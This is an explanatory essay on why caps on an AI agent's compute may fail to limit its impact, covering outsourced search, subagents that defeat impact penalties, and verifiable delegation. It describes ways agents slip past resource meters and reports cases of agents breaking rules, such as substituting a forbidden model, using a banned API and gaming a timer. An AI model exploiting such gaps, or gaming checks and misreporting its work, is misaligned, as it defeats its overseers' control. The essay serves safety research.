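# Outsourced search for high-leverage actions and the limits of an AI agent's resource accounting

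## Why would a cap on an agent's resources limit the high-leverage actions it can find?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often over many steps and with little supervision. Designers who worry that an agent might do too much sometimes propose limiting the tokens, processor time, energy or money it can use. They hope that an agent with few resources can have only small effects.

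A cap on an agent's computing can fail to limit the actions it finds if someone else does the search. For example, a firm runs an agent that manages its deliveries and allows it ten minutes of processor time a day. The agent uses a few seconds of that time to order a report from a consultancy. The consultancy runs simulations for 5,000 processor-hours, compares several million possible changes to the delivery network and sends back one page recommending that one departure move by twenty minutes. The agent makes the change with one message, and freight across the whole region takes different routes. The agent's log for the day shows well under a minute of computing because it leaves out the consultancy's simulations.

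*Leverage* is the size of an action's effect relative to the resources used to carry it out, and the message about the departure has high leverage. *Leverage search* is generating and comparing possible actions to find one with high leverage. A *meter* is whatever records an agent's use of a resource, and a *cap* is an upper limit on what the meter may record. In the example, the meter records processor time on the firm's own machines, and the cap is ten minutes. *Outsourced search* is leverage search done by someone or something whose work the agent's meter does not record. The consultancy's simulations were also *commissioned search*, because the consultancy ran them only when the agent asked and paid for them. If the consultancy had run them a year earlier for another client, the agent would have bought an *existing result*, which is a finding that someone produced for other reasons before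 the agent looked for it.

Nothing in this story malfunctioned. The meter counted what its specification told it to count, and the specification left the consultancy out.

### Limits on impact and limits on means

People wanted to limit an AI system's effects on the world, whatever its goal, before they thought of capping its resources. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposed giving a powerful system the utility function U = u − μR, where u scores success at the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Change is measured relative to a world in which nobody had managed to switch the system on. One version of R compares the two worlds across millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

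It is hard to define what counts as a change, because every action permanently rearranges atoms and people care about very few of the rearrangements. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) found open problems in choosing which world to compare with, in measuring the difference, and in the system's imperfect predictions of its actions' effects. Setting μ is also hard. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer who lowers it step by step could go directly from a system that does nothing to a dangerous one.

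Limits on an agent's resources look more attractive than limits on its effects, since processor time is easy to count and nobody has to define a large effect. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky (2017) observed that a system with a task of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers, and gave the safety principle as "don't run the search" rather than ensuring that the search returns the right answer. He also noted that more power of either kind helps with almost any goal, so a limit has to hold against a steady incentive to exceed it. A related wiki entry, *minimality principle*, would restrict the breadth of search. Most operations would look for strategies within one domain, and searches across every domain would be rare and visible to the programmers. The forum post *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* proposed penalizing computing power in the system's utility function,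 so that the system has reason to use no more intelligence than the problem needs.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the general idea with a formal result about agents that maximise an imperfect stand-in for what people want. If such an agent is capable enough, it brings about catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the stand-in. If its capabilities are sufficiently constrained, it can improve on the present state of affairs. However, a cap on processor time constrains capabilities only to the extent that they come from the processor time it covers.

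The crudest cap would limit only the energy, money or messages used to carry out an action. It fails because small inputs can have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined a system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein did not want to call this breakfast high-impact, because many minor events could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted which. That judgment would change if the system could work out beforehand which voter and which breakfast would decide the election. The system would then be choosing the winner, even though the breakfast would cost no more. The deliberate act differs from the accident in the search that came before it, so a cap has to cover the search too.

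### The argument from search cost

The repaired argument runs as follows.

1. Among the actions that an agent can afford to carry out, those with high leverage are rare.
2. An agent that does not already know which they are has to generate and compare candidates, and the best candidate it finds tends to improve with the number it compares.
3. Each comparison uses at least some minimum amount of a resource that the meter records.
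4. The cap limits what the meter may record. It therefore limits the number of comparisons, and with it the leverage of the best action that the agent is likely to find.

It seems safe to assume that high-leverage actions are rare in most settings. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), which models research as trying out combinations, repeats a remark attributed to George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. The paper also contains a theorem that quantifies how the best candidate found improves with the number tried. If a searcher draws K candidates independently from any continuous distribution, the chance that one more draw would beat the best so far is about 1/K, multiplied by a random factor that averages one. A search through 100 candidates therefore typically finds something like a one-in-a-hundred action, and has only about a 1% chance of finding a one-in-ten-thousand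 action. This limits what an agent can count on, though a lucky agent may still find an exceptional action on its first attempt.

The claim that comparisons use a metered resource needs qualifying, because an agent may be able to use unmetered resources instead. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists computation, information, money, risk and human attention among the things an agent spends on deciding what to do. If a meter counts only one of these and the others can substitute for it, each comparison can use very little of the metered resource.

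Even where every comparison does use processor time, the argument also assumes, without saying so, that the agent's meter counts all the search that informs its choice. If the cap is B units of the metered resource and examining one candidate uses c units, the agent itself can examine at most B/c candidates. But the leverage of the action it chooses also depends on how many candidates others examined, on its behalf or beforehand, and the cap does not limit that number. In the delivery example, high-leverage changes were rare, and finding one took millions of comparisons and thousands of processor-hours. This is consistent with the argument, but somebody else used those processor-hours, so they did not count toward the agent's cap.

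For deployed systems, the missing premise will often be false. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts tools, money and help from people or other systems among the resources that shape what a deployed system can accomplish, and notes that adding them can change its performance without changing the model's parameters. Some additions will be unreliable or irrelevant to the task, and some will improve monitoring. But testing the model in isolation cannot establish how much search goes into its choices once it is deployed.

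Earlier research on impact measures ran into the same difficulty. Naiff and Goel call a measure indexical if it defines impact by what the agent itself can achieve. An indexical measure that penalises an agent for gaining ability misses ability gained through a *subagent*, meaning an AI process that the agent starts or instructs to do part of its task. It also misses what the agent gets done by persuading a human. Measures defined on the state of the world avoid this gap because they count a change no matter who made it. A cap on an agent's own processor time is easy to apply because processor time is easy to count, but the cap is indexical and so misses work the agent gets others to do.

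### A model of when to stop searching

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) is a forum post on agents whose own thinking is part of the world that their goals refer to. It works out a toy case that gives definite numbers for how much less an agent searches when each comparison uses up resources, and how much of that search comes back when the meter fails to record most of this use.

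An agent looks for a way to do a task. Each option it examines has a value between 0 and 1, every value in that range being equally likely, and examining an option costs c in the same units. The agent may use only an option that it has examined, and it may stop whenever it likes. Let z be the value of the best option so far. The next draw beats z with probability 1 − z. When it does, the improvement averages (1 − z)/2, because the new value is equally likely to fall anywhere between z and 1. The expected gain from one more draw is the product, (1 − z)²/2, and another draw pays while this exceeds c. Setting the two equal gives the stopping point:

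z = 1 − √(2c)

To decide whether to keep searching, the agent only needs to look one draw ahead. Its best option so far never gets worse, so the expected gain from another draw never rises. Once a draw isn't worth the resources it uses, no later draw will be. If c is above one half, even the first draw isn't worth making.

The rule is a special case of an older one. In 1979 the economist Weitzman described a searcher who faces closed boxes, pays to open each one and keeps a single prize. When all the boxes are alike, the searcher should stop once the best prize so far is so good that the expected improvement from opening another box no longer exceeds the cost of opening it. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) surveys later variants of the problem. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies the idea to language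 models, treating each generated answer as a box. Its stopping rule matched the quality of the usual practice, which is to generate a fixed number of answers and keep the best, while generating 15–35% fewer answers on average.

Now let c be 0.02. The agent stops at the first option worth at least 0.80. One draw in five is that good, so it needs five draws on average. Suppose instead that the agent outsources the examining (whether it would choose to depends on its goals and training) and that its meter records only the 0.0002 per option used for asking and reading. The figures below follow from the model, and the last row counts the full 0.02 for every draw.

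| | Own search | Outsourced search |
|---|---|---|
| Metered cost per draw | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Value at which the agent stops | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average number of draws | 5 | 50 |
| Average value of the option taken | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Average total on the meter | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average total at full cost | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The agent's metered resource use falls to a tenth while the search behind its decision grows tenfold, so an operator who watched only the meter would conclude that the agent had become more frugal. When all resources are counted, the outsourced search uses as much as the best conceivable option is worth. An agent that had to account for all of them would have stopped searching sooner.

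Kinniment's c is a penalty for each option examined, which the agent weighs against the benefit of searching, whereas a cap is a fixed allowance. This difference affects the size of the gap. With an allowance of 0.10 and no reason to save any of it, an agent that uses 0.02 per option examines five options, and the best of them averages 0.83. If each option uses only 0.0002, the agent examines 500, and the best averages 0.998. Reducing the metered use per option by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the number of options examined by 100 under a cap, but only by 10 (the square root of 100) when the agent faces a penalty per option.

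The assumption of uniform values is less artificial than it looks. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) scores each answer from a language model by the share of other answers to the same prompt that it would beat. These scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as the underlying distribution is continuous. But a rank measures only how rare an action is, while leverage depends on how large its effect is.

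### Heavy tails

In the uniform model, the gap in the meter does little harm. No action can be worth more than 1, the agent already gets 0.90 on its own, and fifty draws instead of five add a tenth. The gap does more harm if leverage has a heavy tail, so that very large values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2, the probability that a draw exceeds x is 1/x², so an action with twice the leverage is four times as rare. Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, which dates from 2014, proved an approximation for the expected best of n draws from distributions with such tails. The approximation is (nC)^(1/α) · Γ(1 − 1/α), where α is the tail index, C is a scale constant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In this example, C is 1 and Γ(1/2) is √π, or about 1.77,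 so the expected best is about 1.77√n. Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017) later tightened the error bound in *Max K-armed bandit*, and for an exact Pareto distribution the error shrinks to zero as n grows.

The next table compares this with the uniform distribution and an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit but has a thin tail.

| Distribution of leverage | Expected best of 100 draws | Expected best of 10,000 draws | Ratio |
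|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1.01 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Pareto, tail index 2, minimum 1 | 18 | 177 | 10 |

Searching a hundred times as much raises average leverage by 1% in the first row and multiplies it by ten in the last. With a tail index of 1.5, the average would grow about 22-fold. A few enormous draws pull these averages up, and half of all 100-draw searches in the Pareto case find nothing above about 12. The median result grows at the same rate, though, and reaches about 120 with 10,000 draws.

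A cap also matters more here because a price alone restrains the agent very little. In the Pareto case, the expected excess of a new draw over z is 1/z, so the agent stops once its best draw reaches z = 1/c. When c is 0.02, it keeps drawing until it finds a value of at least 50, which takes 2,500 draws on average. Lowering c to 0.0002 raises that threshold to 5,000 and the average number of draws to 25 million. A firm cap of 100 draws would keep the average best at 18 under either price, as long as the cap counted every draw.

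We would need empirical evidence to tell which row of the table describes the actions open to a real agent, and the nearest evidence comes from economics and concerns inventions. Jones contrasts two explanations of steady growth. In one, researchers draw ideas from a Pareto distribution, and the number of valuable new ideas each year should stay constant. In the other, they draw from a thin-tailed distribution but try out combinations at an explosive rate, and the number should rise. Counts of patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favours thin tails. This is some reason not to assume that the Pareto row applies, but the productivity of inventions may differ from the leverage of an agent's actions, and a designer who needs a guarantee cannot rely on the tail being thin.

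### What the models leave out

Both are toy models. Kinniment's model assumes independent draws, a flat cost per draw and an agent with correct beliefs about its situation. It also assumes a perfectly specified measure of thinking, which amounts to assuming the missing premise. Kinniment doubted that anyone could specify such a measure, because a penalty would have to count the thinking an agent delegates against it without also counting all future thinking by humans.

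Agents rarely search at random. An agent with a good theory of its domain tries the most promising candidates first and uses what it learns from each to choose the next. It can find a one-in-ten-thousand action in far fewer than 10,000 comparisons, so a cap calculated by assuming independent draws would be too loose even if the agent's resource use were measured perfectly. A supplier can search in the same way, and a specialist firm may well have a better theory than the agent.

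The models also assume the agent can learn an option's exact value for no more than c. In practice estimates are noisy, and the option that looks best out of 10,000 is quite likely to be one whose value was overestimated. This makes the heavy-tailed figures too high, especially for outsourced search, where the agent may have to trust the supplier's estimate unless checking an answer takes far fewer resources than finding it. The models also score options by their value to the agent. An option can score well by doing a modest job neatly, so the models link search to large effects only where large effects serve the goal.

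The computation an agent uses to choose a plan is also hard to distinguish from the computation it uses to carry the plan out. Kinniment expected any workable penalty to apply to computation in general, including execution. The agent would then search less and also favour plans that are simple to carry out. A designer could not easily adjust one effect without changing the other.

Finally, the models don't include time. Jacobson and colleagues penalize waiting as well as generating answers, and in their system a slow first batch makes a second one less likely. Outsourcing may remove nearly all the computation from an agent's resource count and still leave it waiting weeks for a report. In that case, an agent with a deadline would stop well before the fifty draws in the first table.

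## Would an agent send its search elsewhere to save its budget?

An agent can have a reason to outsource its search without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it values a result at its expected value minus λ for each unit of resources on its meter. If it does the search itself, it gets v₁ − λc, where v₁ is the expected value of the result and c is what the search adds to the meter. If it uses a supplier, it gets v₂ − λp, where v₂ is the expected value of the supplier's result and p is what the meter records for placing the order and reading the answer. When the two results are equally good, the agent prefers the supplier whenever p is less than c. The supplier's own resource use doesn't affect this choice, so in the uniform model above, the agent would choose the same way whether the supplier used 0.02 per option or 20.

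A business makes a similar calculation when it buys a component instead of making it. But the business pays in money, and over time the supplier's price has to cover the supplier's costs, so the buyer bears most of them. If the meter counts only the agent's own tokens or processor time, p doesn't have to reflect the resources the supplier uses.

The incentive also depends on λ. Under a penalty per unit, λ is the penalty. Under a cap, λ is what one more unit of allowance would be worth to the agent, which is zero if the agent would leave part of the allowance unused. For example, the two research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had budgets for their own tokens, external computing and time, and could check all three at any time. Both runs ended with less than half the API budget spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline,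 shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A cap that loose gives an agent no budget reason to outsource. The agent may still outsource because the supplier's results are better, and the meter will not count the outside search.

### Economising, exploiting a gap and concealing

The delivery agent in the earlier example could have ordered its report for different reasons. It may have been trying to save effort, because the consultancy was an approved supplier and an order took seconds. It may have worked out that the firm's meter leaves out the consultancy's simulations and exploited that gap, in which case it would have acted differently if the meter had included them. Or it may have been trying to hide the work, for instance by describing the invoice as something else.

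An agent that buys a search to save its budget can leave the same records as one that does so to avoid the meter, with the same order, the same invoice and the same few seconds of processor time. The effect on the region's freight is also the same. A rule that counted the 5,000 processor-hours only when the agent meant to avoid the meter would require proof of motive and would miss ordinary purchases, which are probably the most common case. The rule therefore has to cover ordinary purchases too, which also closes the gap for agents that might exploit it on purpose.

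An accounting rule can't deal with concealment, because it works from records and a hidden order leaves a false record or none. The designer has to control the agent's channels to the outside world instead. Motive also affects how long an incomplete rule will keep working. An agent trying to save resources uses whatever gaps happen to lie on its most efficient route, while an agent that looks for gaps may find ones the designer never thought of.

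### What agents have done under budgets

None of the experiments described here made an agent choose between searching for a high-leverage action itself and having others search for it. Several do show whether agents move work from a resource that the meter counts to one that it does not.

The clearest numbers come from Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained small language models to complete tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing code. In one set-up the budget counted steps but not calls to the apps, and an agent could make several calls in one step. Agents rewarded only for task success made about one call per step whatever the budget. Agents also rewarded for staying within budget made around 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to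 1.6 when they had 32. These agents shifted work into the uncounted calls, and shifted more of it when they had fewer steps. The prompt advised every agent to combine calls, so this was ordinary economising.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to make agents shift work outside their token allowance. Each agent had to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items with 5 million tokens, far too few to run every item through its own language model. Calls to that model counted against the allowance, but work on a local graphics processor was limited only by a ten-hour time limit. In 60 runs with ten models, the agents usually built a program or a small model that could process the items without using any more tokens. On a task of matching products to search queries, Anthropic's Opus 5 kept about 82% of its normal score at a reported cost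 of $26, compared with an estimated $17,273 for running every item through the model.

One of the solutions that used less of the budget also relied on work done elsewhere. In both of its runs on a task of extracting product details, Sonnet 5 ran a ready-made small model over all the items without training it further. The token meter did not count the computation that had gone into making that model. The runs scored only 0.19 and 0.11, whereas Sonnet 5 would have scored 0.44 by doing the extraction itself. Agents could not outsource the work to other large models, because Sonthalia and colleagues let each agent call only its own model's API so that none would score better merely through access to those models.

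*PostTrainBench* (2026) describes cases in which agents broke the rules by using outside computation. The agents had ten hours on a single H100 processor to improve a small base model, and were not allowed to substitute a finished one. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's own instruction-tuned model and admitted this in a note in its code. Developers typically use thousands of processor-hours to produce such a model, and none of that time was counted in the agent's ten hours. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged early on that it must not use OpenAI's API to generate training data, but did so more than four hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context. A Claude agent also considered using the instruction-tuned model, but reread its instructions and ruled it out. Such cases seem to have been rare. The audit found one substituted model, compared with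 23 flags for contamination with test data.

Training can have a similar effect even if the model never reasons about the meter. *CUDA-L1* (2025) rewarded a language model for writing fast code for graphics processors, but its timer covered only the main queue of operations. In the first version, 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) ran work in other queues, which gave an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. The developers judged that changing the prompt would not be enough, so they made the timer wait for every queue. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports the same general behaviour in later agents and adds checks for it. The work in these cases stayed on the same machine, but the programs scored well because the measurement missed some of it, as it would if an agent sent work to a supplier.

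When the accounting does include outside work, trained agents respond to its price. *xRouter* (2025) describes a model that either answers a question itself or passes it to outside models. The model earns no reward for a failure and a larger reward for a success that costs less. In *E³-Orch* (2026), a coordinator learned to choose between a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems and from 62% to 77% on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks. It fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, where the stronger model was worth the extra cost. Price seems to matter less without such training. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 sent most of its calls to GPT-5 when acting as coordinator, while a much smaller model trained for the role did better at lower cost.

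Two papers also give evidence that agents handle budgets badly. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models six problems to solve under one shared budget and compared their scores with what the best allocation would have achieved, based on each model's results on single problems. The models fell short in 71 of 72 comparisons. When they worked without tools under the looser of two budgets, four of the six main models would have done better by dividing their tokens equally among the problems. *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents consistently underestimated the budget they would need. An agent that underestimates how much budget its own search will use will outsource less often than the comparison of p with c implies. But these are failures of skill, so a designer should not count on them lasting.

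*Instrumental Choices* (2026) has a design that could help fill the gap in the evidence. An agent has to keep one team within its cloud credits and finds a tool that can move credits from another team. The written policy forbids the transfer, permits it or makes it irrelevant to success, depending on the variant. A test of outsourced leverage search could keep the task fixed, offer the agent an outside searcher and vary only whether the meter counts the searcher's work. The experimenters would measure how often the agent used the searcher and how large the effects of the agent's chosen actions were.

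### Could a penalty on thinking protect itself?

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, the forum post behind the stopping model, offers some hope that a penalty on computation would restrain an agent even if the agent could escape it by delegating computation. Delegating would be extremely good by the agent's own standards, but the agent has to find that action first, and until it has delegated something, its thinking still incurs a large penalty. It therefore takes the first plan that is good enough. If most adequate plans involve no delegation, the agent may well never examine one that does.

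In the uniform model with c at 0.02, the agent accepts one option in five. If the best two options in every thousand are the ones that delegate, the chance that the first acceptable option is one of them is 0.002/0.2, or 1%. An agent whose search used none of its budget would continue until it found one that delegates.

A commenter objected that the agent could build an unconstrained copy of itself, because its goal covers only its own thinking. Kinniment replied that the argument already assumes a measure of resource use that poor. Building a copy is another way around the constraint that a restrained agent might never find.

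The post itself raises a more serious objection. The restraint depends on the penalty, so an agent that escapes the penalty completely will search as hard as it can from the next step on. If the chance of escape is p at every step, the chance of at least one escape in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, this is about 10% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500. To keep the total at 1% over 100 steps, p would have to be about 0.01%. Kinniment concluded that the scheme would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or some further technique to keep the restraint in place.

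A constant p may be too optimistic, because a partial escape makes the next one more likely. If the agent finds a way to reduce its metered cost per option to 0.0002, it will accept only one option in fifty. The delegating options then make up a tenth of the acceptable ones, so p rises from 1% to 10%. Kinniment warned that this feedback could cause sudden changes in behaviour when a designer adjusts the strength of the penalty or when the agent comes to expect larger rewards.

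The argument also assumes that delegation is hard to find. That may be true of an elaborate scheme for avoiding a penalty, but a deployed agent often starts with a list of tools and services, and handing the work to one of them may be the first plan it considers. If one acceptable plan in ten uses an outside searcher, the agent has a 65% chance of using one within ten steps. A firm cap also gives the agent no reason to settle for a plan while some of its allowance remains.

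### Armstrong's subagents

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact proposal described earlier, found a related weakness in penalties on an agent's power. The best known of these is the attainable-utility penalty of Turner and colleagues:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent has a list of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward it could expect on goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. An action that sharply raises these values has changed the agent's power, even if the agent never pursues any of the goals.

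Every Q in the formula describes what one particular agent could achieve, so the measure is indexical. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, imagined a robot that has to get a robot, either itself or another, onto a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button, which starts eight moves away. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one and would trigger a penalty, so the robot has to either take a detour of 28 turns or build a second robot from parts and send it along the short route, which takes nine. The second robot passes within one move of the red button, but the penalty stays at zero because the first robot is still eight moves away. Building the second robot is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns and doesn't itself trigger a penalty.

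In a companion post, *Appendix*, the helper also becomes powerful. Any robot that reaches certain squares along a corridor gains the ability to teleport. The penalty keeps the first robot two moves away from these squares, so it zigzags along the corridor. If it builds a helper and stands still, the helper can walk to the nearest such square and teleport to the goal. The helper has the same objective as its builder, including the penalty, but the penalty still refers to the builder's power.

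This works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could order the helper to move onto the red button, its own Q values would include what the helper can do, and the penalty would rise. An agent that outsources search to a consultancy never had that control. A cap on processor time is weaker still, because it wouldn't count even a perfectly obedient helper running on another machine.

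The results also depend on which baseline the measure compares the actual world with. An inaction baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, and a stepwise baseline is the world in which it skipped only its latest action. With a stepwise baseline, an agent can stop acting once it has built its helper. The two worlds are then identical, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that a subagent completely undermines every impact measure with this baseline. The table combines that result with Armstrong's conclusions for the inaction baseline.

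| Measure | What it penalises | Does a subagent neutralise it? Stepwise baseline | Does a subagent neutralise it? Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Differences between two worlds across a vast number of measurements | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Loss of the ability to reach other states | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals | Yes | Mostly |

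Twenty billion questions, a version of Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, still works in the last column because it is not indexical. In Armstrong's analysis, a subagent lets an agent become stronger than an indexical measure was meant to allow, but not weaker. Of the two indexical measures, relative reachability still serves its purpose because it guards mainly against lost abilities, whereas attainable utility largely fails because it guards against excessive power.

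Armstrong's examples are small grid worlds designed to expose the problem, and they do not show that every agent could build a suitable helper. He argued that a capable agent would probably manage it, since it would have many more actions to choose from and a human had already found solutions in simple cases. He also noted that the problem can arise without a subagent, because an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions, for example by making itself unable to turn towards the red button. A ban on subagents would therefore not fully solve the problem.

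### Who counts as a subagent?

A designer might try to extend the meter to everything an agent's subagents do, but that requires defining a subagent. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong called this "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspected it has no solution. He had pointed out that the first robot could set a boulder rolling along the corridor instead of using a helper. It makes little sense to ask where else the boulder could have gone, but a robot with a fixed program has no more choice than the boulder.

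An imperfect definition also gives an agent a reason to work just outside it. *tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* considers a rule that an AI system must have little influence on the world if it stops. The rule would motivate the system to create powerful subagents that carefully undo their earlier influence if anyone destroys the system.

The definition of a subagent has to include a person the agent hires but exclude most of the people it affects. Defining a subagent as anything the agent builds or starts would exclude the consultancy in the delivery example. Defining it as anyone who follows the agent's orders would exclude a contractor who chooses their own methods. A test based on payment would include the consultancy but miss a volunteer who answers the agent's question on a forum. A test based on causal influence would include all of them, but also every haulier who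 replans a route because the agent moved a departure. Counting the hauliers' planning against the agent's allowance could use it up after one useful action.

People settle such questions with complicated rules about responsibility. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on Carl's age and many other things, and the commenter expected a robust impact measure to need similar detail about its surroundings. Another commenter called responsibility a red herring. That may be right for an impact measure, which can count the broken vase without blaming anyone, but a budget has to attribute each piece of work to somebody.

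It may be easier to classify the work than the worker. The consultancy's simulations informed the agent's choice and would not have been run without its order. The hauliers' planning came after the choice and had no influence on it. A rule that counted work against the agent's budget only if it met both conditions, informing the choice and depending on the agent's order, would include the simulations but not the hauliers' planning, and nobody would have to decide whether a consultancy is a subagent.

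## Can an agent that computes little obtain answers that are costly to find?

Opening a combination lock with a million settings by trial and error takes 500,000 tries on average. An agent capped at 100 tries has one chance in 10,000 of opening the lock by itself, but if it hires a locksmith to find the combination, it needs only one try to check the answer. It doesn't have to trust the locksmith, because a wrong combination leaves the lock shut.

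Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. One example is whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it.

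The lock is an unusually easy case, though, because a single try can confirm that a combination works. An agent that wanted to confirm by itself that no combination works, or that an action is the best of a million, would have to repeat the whole search. Much of the theory of weak checkers with strong helpers is about how to avoid repeating the search.

### Oracles and interactive proofs

The simplest model of a helper is an oracle. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) defines an oracle as a black box that can solve certain problems in a single step. Each question counts as one step for the agent, however long the answer would take to work out. An agent can search even with an oracle that only answers yes or no. It can ask whether the combination is above 500,000, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Twenty questions are enough, because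 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

Theorists deliberately count solving a hard problem as one step, so they can study what would follow if it took almost no computation. A meter that records an agent's order to a consultancy as a few seconds of processor time also leaves out the work of finding the answer, though its designer probably didn't intend this.

Unlike an oracle, which is right by definition, a supplier may be careless or dishonest. *Interactive proofs* allow for this. A prover with a lot of computing power states an answer, and a verifier with little computing power asks a series of partly random questions about it. Thaler, Roberts and colleagues (2012) give the two requirements in *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs*. A prover who answers correctly and follows the protocol must convince the verifier, and a prover who lies must fail with high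 probability.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. Through an interactive proof, a verifier that could never examine every line of play can still become almost certain of the answer.

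In Shamir's theorem, the verifier's work grows as a power of the question's length, so it may exceed an agent's tight compute cap, and the exchange can take many rounds. The theorem also puts no limit on the prover's computing power. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) points out that even an honest prover in the earlier protocols needs more than polynomial time, including for problems that are easy to solve directly. The theorem therefore describes what a weak verifier could check in principle, but no supplier could provide such proofs for large questions.

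The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, first published in 2008, needs only a prover of realistic computing power. It treats the computation as a circuit made of layers of simple operations, each acting on the results of the layer below. The prover makes a claim about the output. The verifier uses random challenges to reduce this to a claim about the layer below, and repeats the process down to the input, where it can check the final claim itself. To expose false claims, the protocol uses an error-correcting code, which makes the encoded versions of two inputs differ almost everywhere even if the inputs differ in a single place. A prover that gives one false value must therefore either contradict itself later or make a final claim that is almost certainly wrong.

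Let n be the length of the input, S the number of operations and d the number of layers. The prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, so it can be far less than the time needed for the computation. In one run, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most one half, and twenty independent runs reduce this to less than one in a million. These bounds hold even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power.

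Brute-force search suits this protocol. A circuit can score a million candidates in parallel and pick the best in a knockout tournament, which takes 20 rounds of pairwise comparisons. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the supplier's work but adds only one round. A supplier could therefore prove that its proposal scores highest among the million candidates on an agreed formula, while the agent does only a tiny fraction of the work.

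The protocol is much less useful for other kinds of search. The verifier has to read the whole input, and a short rule has to generate the circuit, because the verifier has no time to read a long description. The circuit must also have few layers. A simulation that advances hour by hour needs more layers for every hour it covers, and a search that uses each result to choose the next candidate needs more layers for every candidate it tries. Later work by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, which Goldwasser and colleagues describe, covers any polynomial-time computation without limiting the number of layers, but it relies on cryptographic assumptions.

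Proving an answer also takes much more computation than finding it. In 2012, Thaler and colleagues used graphics processors to reduce the slowdown to between 100 and 500 times the original computation. Ten years later, Woodcock and colleagues found that proving was still so demanding that working systems could handle only fairly small computations. The extra computation is a serious obstacle for the supplier. The agent's meter would not record it, although the supplier's price might reflect it.

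A cap on an agent's own computation therefore does not by itself cap the difficulty of the answers the agent can obtain and verify. The cap still limits the length of the questions the agent can read and the amount of checking it can do, but neither limit is a good guide to how many candidates the supplier examined.

### Paying for honest answers

An agent may be able to do without a proof if it pays the supplier in a way that makes the true answer earn the most. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) design payments that do this without the payer ever checking that the answer is correct, assuming the prover wants only to maximise its expected payment.

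Their main example asks how many of the possible settings of a logical formula's variables make the formula true. The same method works for an agent that wants to know what share of a million possible actions would achieve some goal. The supplier reports a share p. The agent then picks one action at random, tests it and pays according to a scoring rule, which is a formula that rewards forecasts for accuracy:

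- If the action works, the payment is 2p − p² − (1 − p)² + 1.
- If it fails, the payment is 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² + 1.

If the true share is q, the average payment is 2 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)². Only the last term depends on the report p, so the average payment is highest when p equals q. If the true share is 0.30, the average payment is 1.58 for an honest report and 1.56 for a report of 0.40. The agent has received a reliable statement about a million actions after testing only one of them.

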